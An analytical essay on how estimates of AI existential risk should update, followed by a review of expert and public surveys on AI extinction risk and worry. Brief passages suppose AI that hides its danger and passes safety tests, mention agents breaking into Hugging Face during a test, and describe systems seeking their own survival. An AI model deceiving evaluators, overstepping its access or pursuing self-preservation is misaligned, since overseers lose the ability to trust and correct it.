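Leila says 18% today. If she trusts the reaction she would have up close, she should say 42%.

A bookmaker who knows this can exploit her. He offers to buy a ticket from her for $30 if the model turns out to be scary smart. The ticket pays $100 if doom occurs. (This example assumes that somebody could still collect the winnings.) Leila expects to value the ticket at $20 in that case, so she agrees. When the model arrives, she puts doom at 50% and has to sell the ticket for $30, although she now values it at $50.

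Carlsmith stops there, but the bookmaker can turn Leila's mistake into a certain loss. If the model is scary smart, he sells the ticket back to her for $45, which she considers a bargain, and she is $15 poorer whether or not doom occurs. To profit if it isn't, he also pays her $3 today for a ticket that pays $10 in that case. Leila values that ticket at $2, so she accepts. She ends up $12 poorer if the model is scary smart and $7 poorer if it isn't. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

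People can refuse suspicious bets, as one commenter pointed out, but Leila could make the same mistake in an ordinary decision. She might turn down a job in AI safety because her estimate of 18% doesn't seem high enough to change careers, then regret it when the model she expected is released and her estimate rises to 50%.

### 5% overall, 65% for the technology

Carlsmith's own estimate had a similar problem. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and the chance that people would be able to build the necessary systems by then at 65%. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, and would plan with an understanding of what power would let them do.

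The catastrophe he described can't happen without such systems, so all of the 5% has to come from the 65% of cases in which they exist:

5% ÷ 65% ≈ 7.7%

He therefore implied that, once such systems existed, he would on average be about 92% confident that humanity would avoid this catastrophe. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

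In May 2022, he added a note to the report saying his estimate had risen above 10%. By the 1/*x* rule, he should have thought in 2021 that the estimate had at most a 50% chance of ever doubling, and it had doubled in about a year. Greater confidence that the technology was coming can't explain this on its own, because even certainty would have taken him only from 5% to 7.7%. He must also have come to think the technology would be more dangerous.

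Carlsmith isn't sure whether new evidence justified the change or his first figure was wrong. He recommends saying "oops" in such cases instead of keeping a new estimate low to make the old one look consistent. The rule can show that two estimates are inconsistent, but the earlier one may be the mistake.

### Waterfalls and quiet years

Some people should expect to become more pessimistic. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You also think there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign after a mile and raise your estimate of dying to 10%.

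The same can happen with AI. Suppose a woman thinks that advanced AI has a 65% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If she sees no danger without advanced AI, her estimate today is 6.5%. She can predict that it will probably rise to 10% when the technology arrives, even though she expects no catastrophe. That is a rise by a factor of about 1.54, and its 65% chance of happening is the maximum the rule allows, since 1/1.54 is 65%.

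Under the rule, she could not expect a much larger rise. A rise from 6.5% to 50% is a factor of 7.7, so it should have at most a 13% chance. If she reaches 50% when advanced AI arrives as expected, either she has also learned something else or her 10% did not reflect what she would really think in that case.

Carlsmith adds the condition that the traveller cannot tell a big waterfall from a small one until it is too late. If tests on weaker AI systems could reveal how dangerous the stronger ones will be, the woman should expect those tests to change her estimate before the stronger systems arrive. Since she thinks advanced AI would probably be safe, the tests would be more likely to lower her estimate than to raise it.

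Estimates can also fall predictably. Suppose a man thinks that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year from 2027 to 2050, and none after that. At the start of 2027, he puts the chance of catastrophe at 21.4% (1 − 0.99^24). If no catastrophe happens that year, he should lower this to 20.6%, and if none has happened by the start of 2050, his estimate should be 1%. Each year he can be 99% sure that his estimate will fall slightly, but this small, likely fall is balanced by the 1% chance that it will jump to 100%.

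His estimate falls even though AI gets no safer from year to year. If his worry is about the coming year, he has no reason to worry less.

### Does evidence lead toward the truth?

Carlsmith suggests that people should usually expect new evidence to move them toward what they already think is true. So a sceptic about AI risk should expect to become more sceptical, and a sceptic who keeps getting more worried should take that as a warning. He allows for exceptions like the waterfall, but some readers rejected even the general claim. In the man's case, if the catastrophe comes in 2050, 23 harmless years will have moved him steadily away from the truth.

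Both sides have a point, because the average change and the most likely change can go in opposite directions. Hart and Rinott (2020) proved in *Posterior Probabilities* that if a hypothesis is true, a person who updates correctly will on average raise her estimate of it, unless the evidence is completely uninformative. A companion paper, also called *Posterior Probabilities* (2022), extends this to a series of observations, each of which raises the estimate on average.

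Applied to Leila's corrected figures, the theorem gives the following results.

| | Chance that the model is scary smart | Her average estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Doom is coming | 95% | 48% |
| Doom is not coming | 69% | 38% |

She starts at 42%, so on average she moves toward the truth whether or not doom is coming. But even if it isn't, there is a 69% chance that the model will be scary smart and she will move away from the truth, to 50%. Becoming more worried is therefore weak evidence that a sceptic is reasoning badly. Whether she is depends on what she expected to see along the way.

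Hart and Rinott caution that the average estimate can move in the wrong direction when a hypothesis covers several possibilities and only one of them is true. Their example has three equally likely possibilities. Suppose these are that AI is safe, that it is dangerous and misbehaves openly, and that it is dangerous but hides it. With their figures, a safety test finds misbehaviour 3/8 of the time if AI is safe, 3/4 of the time if it is openly dangerous and 1/2 of the time if it hides the danger. The probability that AI is dangerous starts at 66.7%, but if AI is in fact hiding the danger, the average estimate after the test falls to 65.7%.

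That fall is small, but it would be larger if deceptive systems did better on tests than safe ones. People who fear such systems can therefore expect reassuring evidence before a disaster without contradicting themselves. They would be inconsistent, though, if they counted alarming test results as support for their view and gave reassuring ones no weight.

### Which reaction to trust

The argument that Leila should say 42% assumes that her reaction up close is the better one. Carlsmith considers someone with a phobia of flying who knows that, once on board, she will think a crash much more likely. That knowledge shouldn't make her raise her estimate before she leaves home. A bookmaker could make money by betting with her before and during the flight, but this shows only that her two estimates conflict. The sensible remedy is to ignore the one she makes on the plane.

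Philosophers have debated this assumption in a more general form. Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, is

P(*A* | *p*ₜ(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

In words, if you suppose that your future probability for *A* will be *x*, your current probability for *A* on that supposition should also be *x*. Van Fraassen defended this principle, Reflection, with a Dutch book argument like the one against Leila. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (2022) denies that rationality requires it. Rescorla (2016) reports in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that some authors find Reflection so implausible that they conclude Dutch book arguments involving bets at different times must be flawed. The fear of flying example supports these critics. The averaging rule applies to estimates that respond properly to evidence, so Leila needs some reason to think her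 later estimate will respond that way.

Carlsmith's reason is that his future self will have seen more. He also thinks that seeing something up close helps people grasp what words like "superintelligence" mean. In war, a journalist may have the correct number of casualties, but Carlsmith trusts a soldier on the ground to know what a casualty is. The soldier has learned how bad a casualty is, not how likely one is, so the comparison doesn't support the conclusion Carlsmith needs. If seeing advanced AI had the same effect, it could justify thinking a catastrophe would be worse without changing the estimate of its probability.

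A calm reaction might also be evidence about the risk. Carlsmith used to think that if he couldn't feel the danger, he should perhaps doubt the argument for it. He still thinks people should pause when they don't feel or act as if they believe what they say, and should be wary of anyone who urges them to ignore such reactions. But he now gives his own calm less weight, partly because people also find it hard to feel that they will die, which is no evidence that they won't. Calm is better evidence when it comes from relevant experience than when it comes from being unable to imagine a catastrophe. For example, an engineer who has spent years watching AI systems fail at simple tasks may have noticed something that she can't put into words.

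He applies the same standard to feelings that fade. If he later examines a highly advanced system and finds it less frightening than he expected, he thinks that should count in favour of safety.

Estimates that change with a person's mood are another difficulty. On some days Carlsmith can't see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems oddly specific. A result by Augenblick (2021) implies that if an estimate starts at *p* and ends in certainty, its squared changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*). For a starting estimate of 20%, this is 0.16. A swing from 20% to 30% and back uses up 0.02 (0.1² + 0.1²), so someone who expects one such swing every week for a year expects more than six times as much movement as is consistent with a starting estimate of 20%.

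Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, and different parts come to mind on different days. If so, the average of a person's estimates over several weeks may be a better guide to what she believes than the one she gives on a bad morning.

### From estimates to worry

Carlsmith hopes that people who prepare properly will, on average, be "just as scared" when they meet more advanced systems as they are now. The averaging rule applies to probabilities, not emotions, so it doesn't imply this. It would apply to worry only if worry were proportional to the probability estimate and nothing else that affects worry changed.

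Suppose Leila has corrected her estimate to 42% but only starts to worry about a danger when she puts it above 45%. There is an 80% chance that she will go from calm to worried when the model appears, even though her estimates obey the rule. On the scale where worry rises one step with each tenfold increase in probability, worry can instead be expected to fall. A man whose estimate is 10%, and whose worry is at step 3, might be equally likely to move to 19% or to 1%. His average estimate stays at 10%, but his average worry falls to about 2.6.

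The other condition is even less realistic. By the time an advanced system arrives, any catastrophe may be closer, easier to picture and harder to prevent, and each of these can raise worry even if the estimated probability stays the same. For example, a patient who learns from a scan that she has months to live always knew that she would die, but it would be strange to call her inconsistent for being more afraid now that she knows roughly when.

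Showing that a foreseeable rise in worry is inconsistent requires evidence that the rise came from a higher probability estimate, and that the person had good reason to expect that estimate and to trust it. Asking people for both their worry and their estimate before and after a model's release would show only whether the estimate had changed.

Trying to feel a danger in advance can also do harm. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a response to Carlsmith's essay, a student called Nathan describes beginning, about six months earlier, to feel the truth of beliefs about AI risk that had been only intellectual, and at the same time to feel certain of dying one day. Nathan then became depressed, postponed exams, thought less clearly and was much less motivated to work. Nathan also became more concerned with self-preservation and less with helping others. Nathan did examine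 the arguments about AI more closely and form somewhat better opinions about AI safety, but didn't think these benefits made up for the harm.

This is one person's experience, and Nathan gives several reasons why it may not be typical, including a history of obsessive rumination and other difficulties at the time. His new awareness of death may have harmed him as much as his beliefs about AI did. But another commenter knew of others whose mental health had suffered after they took pessimistic beliefs about AI to heart.

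Carlsmith had warned in his essay that making doom vivid isn't always productive. He replied that how to handle such feelings in practice is a separate question from what can be learned from them about the truth. Nathan's advice is for people who can already act on a belief without feeling it. They can raise their estimate to 42% and change their plans to match, and Nathan thinks some of them would do better not to try to feel it.

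## Expert estimates and expert worry

Carlsmith could compare his estimate of the probability of catastrophe with his feelings about it, but surveys of AI experts usually cover only one of the two. When researchers ask experts for the probability of extinction or something similarly bad, the median answer tends to be 5% or 10%. But when a team in London asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% mentioned existential risk.

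### Three questions about extinction

The most widely quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the survey the group ran in October 2023. The researchers emailed people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Almost all of them answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

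| Outcome in the question | Researchers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. At least half of those asked the first question answered 5% or less, but about a quarter answered roughly 20% or more.

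Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, since the first is one case of the second. Researchers nevertheless gave it a higher median and mean probability, as they had in a smaller survey in 2022. Naming a way for the disaster to happen may have made it easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely, as the availability heuristic would predict. Adding a deadline lowered the estimate slightly, as it should.

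Researchers also answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They had to assume that such machines would exist, then divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction) was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

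That mean is oddly low. Assuming that such powerful machines will exist should raise estimates of extinction from AI, yet researchers who didn't have to assume this gave a higher mean, 16.2%. Dividing 100% among several outcomes may have reminded people of the good ones. Whatever the reason, an expert's worry could seem too high compared with one of her answers and too low compared with the other.

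### The results published in September 2026

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, about 10% of the people invited responded, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

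The doubling of the median overstates how much researchers' views changed. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers answered 10% or more, depending on the wording. In the new survey, 51% did so across all three wordings. When the share of such answers rises just above half, the median can jump from 5% to 10% even if few people have changed their minds.

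The answers were also more than 18 months old by the time they appeared. They predate summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the six venues.

Some of those researchers have given their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate looks close to the median in the December 2024 survey, but that survey's general question had no deadline. If Hubinger sounds more alarmed than a typical respondent, he may simply expect the danger sooner.

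### "What worries you most about AI?"

The Centre for Responsible Innovation at University College London put this question to over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries and let them answer in their own words. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam's summary for the research programme Responsible AI UK, describes how the team sorted 3,718 answers into topics. The team tried automated methods but found that labelling the answers by hand captured more of their variety. Karanam did most of the labelling and acknowledges that the categories partly reflect the team's judgement.

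| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Karanam describes the 3.4% as researchers whose biggest worry was existential risk. But the percentages for all the topics, including the many not in this table, add up to about 137%, so the team must have given some answers more than one label. Some of the 3.4% may have listed extinction alongside other worries.

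The category may also be too narrow, since someone who wrote about losing control of AI could have had extinction in mind without using the word. Even so, the last five topics in the table together cover at most 12% of the answers. A few more people who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of catastrophes such as engineered pandemics.

None of this contradicts a median estimate of 5% or 10%. A probability question measures how likely people think an outcome is, while the London team asked which outcome worries them most. Suppose a researcher puts extinction at 5% and is almost sure that AI-generated lies will distort elections. She may well write "misinformation", which she sees every week. If extinction were every researcher's second-biggest worry, hardly anybody would mention it.

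For this reason, the London survey can't support Karanam's suggestion that AI researchers aren't concerned about existential risk. It supports the weaker claim that other things usually worry them more. When Grace and colleagues listed 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years, 86% of researchers chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, and 73% did for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Researchers evidently think many dangers deserve concern, even ones they wouldn't name first.

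The London answers suggest that experts' worry isn't proportional to expected harm. A 5% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 400 million lives, and deepfakes or lost jobs could hardly do as much harm. Even researchers with very high estimates don't always seem to mention the risk. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 26% of researchers put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 25% or more. If the researchers in the London survey held similar views, over half of those with estimates that high must have written about something outside the last five topics. But the two surveys had different respondents, and those who answered AI Impacts may have been unusually pessimistic.

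### Does the question suggest the threat?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks AI Impacts' survey questions inflate the threat. AI Impacts invited him to take part in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that many of them take "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. He also objects that some questions required researchers to assume that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. He says almost any result from such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

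Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Some critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk. Grace answered that she had written one of the best articles on the case against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct.

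Dietterich's general point is plausible. A researcher who has never considered extinction must enter some number, and 5% may feel modest. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing the experiment in which college graduates' estimates fell sharply when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the question differently. They suspect that the effect would be smaller among AI researchers, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. But this correlation may exist because people who already find the risk alarming spend more time thinking about it.

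His more specific complaint doesn't explain the high estimates. Researchers gave a mean estimate of 9% when told to assume high-level machine intelligence, but means of 14% to 19% on the three extinction questions, which didn't include that assumption. Van Erven's complaint has a similar weakness. The wording that came closest to describing a cause, human inability to control AI, produced the highest estimates, so a more detailed scenario might have made the survey more alarming.

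The open question has the opposite bias. It doesn't mention extinction, so it misses people who would call the risk serious if someone raised it. A survey could measure the effect of prompting by asking some researchers the open question first and a probability question second, and asking other researchers the same questions in reverse order. If the probability question makes people think of extinction, those who answer it first should be more likely to mention extinction in the open question.

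### A million deaths or $100 billion

Experts can also give high probabilities for outcomes far less serious than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

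The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would take no additional measures against AI risks, then assuming that those bodies would take practical, cost-effective ones.

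The average expert gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks if no additional measures were taken. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical measures, both fell to 12%. Only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

"Catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A wave of cyberattacks that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would count. So would the loss of democracy worldwide, which might be far worse than either numerical threshold. This breadth helps explain why environmental harm and unemployment were among the five risks that stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments using a threshold of about 800 million deaths have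 produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the years to 2030.

The experts may also have been unusually worried. Some nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field, which they may take more seriously than others do. Saeri and colleagues accept that both could have raised the estimates. They also warn against combining the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap and share many causes.

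All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, which makes this study more useful than most for comparing concern with probability. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. Instead, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% picked power centralisation and 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities. All three were among the five risks that experts rated most severe, so concern followed estimated harm to some extent.

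One exception was unsafe use of AI and overreliance on it, which ranked eighth as a concern but only 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such risks may be more salient, or may matter to experts in ways that the severity scale missed. The two rankings also came from different groups, since between 34 and 163 specialists rated the severity of each risk, while all the experts could choose any risk as a concern. An expert on cyberattacks who sees students using chatbots to write their essays might choose overreliance without having estimated how much harm it will do.

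### Familiarity and concern

Experts may differ in their concern partly because they know different things. Field asked AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of this idea or had heard only the name. (Field also writes that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be true if the 63% figure is right.) The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk.

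Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and 111 replied. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but Field also approached about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and people from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from that fellowship.

Those ten or so people could account for much of the link between familiarity and concern. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They also knew the safety terms much better. People often go into safety research because they are already concerned, and learn its vocabulary afterwards. Field suggests that teaching the basic concepts would help communication about AI safety, but the survey can't show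 that learning them makes anyone more concerned.

Field's results also show how easily a survey can make experts look either worried or calm. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Neither statement measures how worried the experts themselves feel, and agreeing with both is reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is real but that the best-known people warning about it exaggerate it.

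### Do experts change their minds?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) estimated various existential risks. They spent months trying to persuade one another, but the two groups' estimates hardly converged. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%, which Saeri and colleagues cite as the tournament's estimate. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

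In a follow-up published in 2024, the institute brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and others sceptical, to work out why they disagreed. During the project, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Such small changes can be rational. Both groups knew from the start that well-informed people disagreed with them, and many members had probably heard the main arguments. They also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. By the 1/*x* rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% should think there is at most a 1.2% chance that her estimate will ever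 reach 10%.

AI Impacts' surveys cover a longer period, though each used a new sample. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being possible by 2060. A year later, that date had moved up to 2047, but the answers to the extinction questions had barely changed. Researchers apparently came to think AI was progressing faster without concluding that it was more dangerous overall.

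That combination can make sense. If a technology has a 5% chance of causing extinction whenever it arrives, an earlier arrival brings the danger closer without making it more likely, unless it leaves people too little time to prepare. Since fear responds to nearness, researchers could have become more worried over that year for reasons that would not show up in their answers to a question without a deadline. By the end of 2024, the date had moved to 2042.

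The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a May and June 2026 survey on the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert estimate was 62%, and the median superforecaster estimate was 70%. A single plane crash could meet this threshold, so the estimates are weak evidence about extinction risk. They do show that superforecasters don't dismiss every AI risk, since they were more pessimistic than the experts on this question.

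The news site Cybernews provided a little evidence from after the incidents of summer 2026 by polling 103 AI researchers in early October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% considered it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

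Almost 40% of the researchers in that poll wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) writes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey, apparently the same one, favour slowing or stopping development. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. Opinion may have shifted towards caution, but the questions differ, and 103 respondents are too few to measure the size of any shift.

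### Estimates and worry from the same expert

No published survey seems to have asked the same experts both how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much they worry about it. Saeri and colleagues came closest by asking experts to choose their three top concerns, but these choices don't show how strong each concern is, because even an expert who is calm about everything has to choose three. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern a scenario deserves, which is closer to a judgement about priorities. They also point out that researchers may have considered a scenario concerning because they thought it was disastrous, likely, or both.

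Brauner and colleagues' German experts rated both likelihood and personal risk, but a rating of risk isn't a report of worry.

Interviews can provide both an estimate and a reaction from the same person. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed in 2026 with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half and compared it to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Nanda's figure is no higher than the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, so researchers can find their own estimates outrageous even when those estimates are moderate compared with their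 peers' answers.

Nanda still works in the industry but says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Someone who knew only that Nanda stayed and Ladish left could easily misjudge how likely each man thinks a catastrophe is, or how much it frightens him.

These interviews, like Bengio's and Hinton's accounts of their own feelings, can't show how common such reactions are. Palisade found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had published 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed.

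## Public estimates and public worry since 2023

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100 and how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Nobody seems to have asked AI experts for both an estimate and a level of worry. The public's median estimate was 15%, higher than the 5% or 10% that AI researchers typically give. Yet 68% of people said they worried "only a little bit" or not at all.

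Estimates varied widely around the median. The most common estimate was about 1%, and about 13% of adults would have chosen exactly zero, while a minority with very high estimates raised the mean to 26%.

### Calm at 15%

Half of adults put the chance of extinction at about 15% or more, but only 32% worried more than a little. Even if everyone in that 32% had a high estimate, at least about 18% of adults gave extinction that high a chance and worried a little at most.

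They may have been thinking of other harms when they answered the worry question. Their estimates may also have been less firm than they look. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities had asked a similar question with verbal answers, and 66% of people chose "not at all likely". If the two samples held similar views, roughly half of adults would call extinction "not at all likely" in words and then enter a number above zero. The longer time frame in June explains some of this, since the April questions covered only 10 and 50 years. But someone who chose "not at all likely" in April and entered 15% in June may not have changed her mind, and her low level of worry fits the first answer much better than the second.

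The June survey began three days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so comparing it with the April survey gives a rough idea of whether the publicity frightened people. Worry hardly changed between the two surveys. The share who didn't worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. Rethink Priorities calculated that a randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, where 50% would mean no difference. The two surveys asked about probability in different forms, so they don't show whether estimates changed.

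### Who worried more

Rethink Priorities (2023) tested whether people with higher estimates were also more worried, using the answers of the 2,444 adults in its April survey. It used a regression, which estimates how strongly each belief is related to worry when the other beliefs and characteristics such as age, income and party stay the same.

Worry tracked estimated probability in the weak sense that people who thought AI was more likely to cause extinction within 50 years also worried more. But worry was more strongly linked to the expectation that AI would do more harm than good. Rethink Priorities suggests that job losses and similar harms are easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may dwell on them because they feel they can do something about them.

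The comparison was somewhat biased against extinction beliefs as a predictor of worry. The worry question was about negative effects in general, so a question about general harm was bound to match it better. Holding the harm question constant also hides part of the influence of extinction beliefs. If someone comes to believe that AI will probably wipe out humanity, concludes from this that it will do more harm than good, and starts to worry, the regression would attribute much of that worry to the second belief, although it came from the first.

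Rethink Priorities asked about worry and likelihood separately because it considered the word "concerned" ambiguous. The polling company YouGov had used that word the same month, when it asked people how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the YouGov poll that Rethink Priorities discusses, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause extinction. These figures are so close that many people may have treated the two questions as the same. In Rethink Priorities' own April survey, only 28% worried at least a fair amount in daily life.

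YouGov's likelihood question also had no deadline. When Rethink Priorities added one, 22% of people thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years.

### With and without a prompt

All these questions mention AI and extinction together. A person might give a fairly high estimate when asked but never connect the two on her own. To measure the risk's salience, pollsters need a question that doesn't suggest the answer.

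The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of these risks, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, in order of probability. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if their list includes "AI", "robots", "computers" or something similar. The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in a later survey.

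Each survey had only 300 participants, so the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is much too large to be. The participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and the Observatory accepts that the method is crude and that some people don't take the questions seriously. The Observatory also asked directly for the probability of extinction, and many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they showed no sign of having thought of AI as an existential risk. Still, it says the two measures usually showed similar trends.

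Readers of the results pointed out that listing a threat in the top three is weak evidence of how likely someone thinks it is. One person might list AI because she thinks it has a 40% chance of ending humanity, and another because she needed a third item after nuclear war and climate change. Someone else might give AI a 10% chance and leave it out because three other dangers seem worse.

Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a similar open question between 31 July and 2 August 2024, and weighted the answers to represent the population. About 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, and 25% cosmic events such as asteroids. When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes in 2023 and let them choose up to three, 17% chose AI or robots.

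AI probably scored higher in the YouGov poll (17%) than in the open survey (9%) because the poll listed it as an option. Most people in the poll seem to have chosen only two causes, while nearly everyone in the open survey wrote down three, so AI should otherwise have scored lower in the poll, as climate change did (38%). Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find extinction from AI plausible once someone mentions it, or that they may already have thought of it but feared looking silly. Only the first explanation would mean that the risk has low salience.

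Few people chose AI from other lists either. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey of Americans, 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction and 42% picked nuclear war. In a YouGov comparison of several Western countries, 9% to 16% of people put robots or AI among their top three causes, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war.

Another way to measure salience is to ask what AI brings to mind. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports a British poll from the week of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, when newspapers were full of warnings about human survival. Only 18% of people said they first thought of risks to humanity's survival, while 50% first thought of everyday matters such as jobs. The figures had barely changed since YouGov had last asked. If worry depends on how often a risk comes to mind, a person who mostly thinks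 about AI in connection with work can believe the warnings and still worry little.

### Extinction is likely, but other issues come first

The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

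A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably end humanity but didn't name it among their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did name AI. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI, compared with 5% or 6% of the other voters, and rounding alone could account for that difference. On these figures, expecting extinction made almost no difference to whether a voter ranked AI first or second.

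Voters who didn't name AI may still care about it, because they could name only two issues. A man who can't pay his rent might name housing and health care even if he is also frightened of AI. Or he might think that extinction is a century away, or that no candidate would do anything about it. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could change quickly once they do. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would change it.

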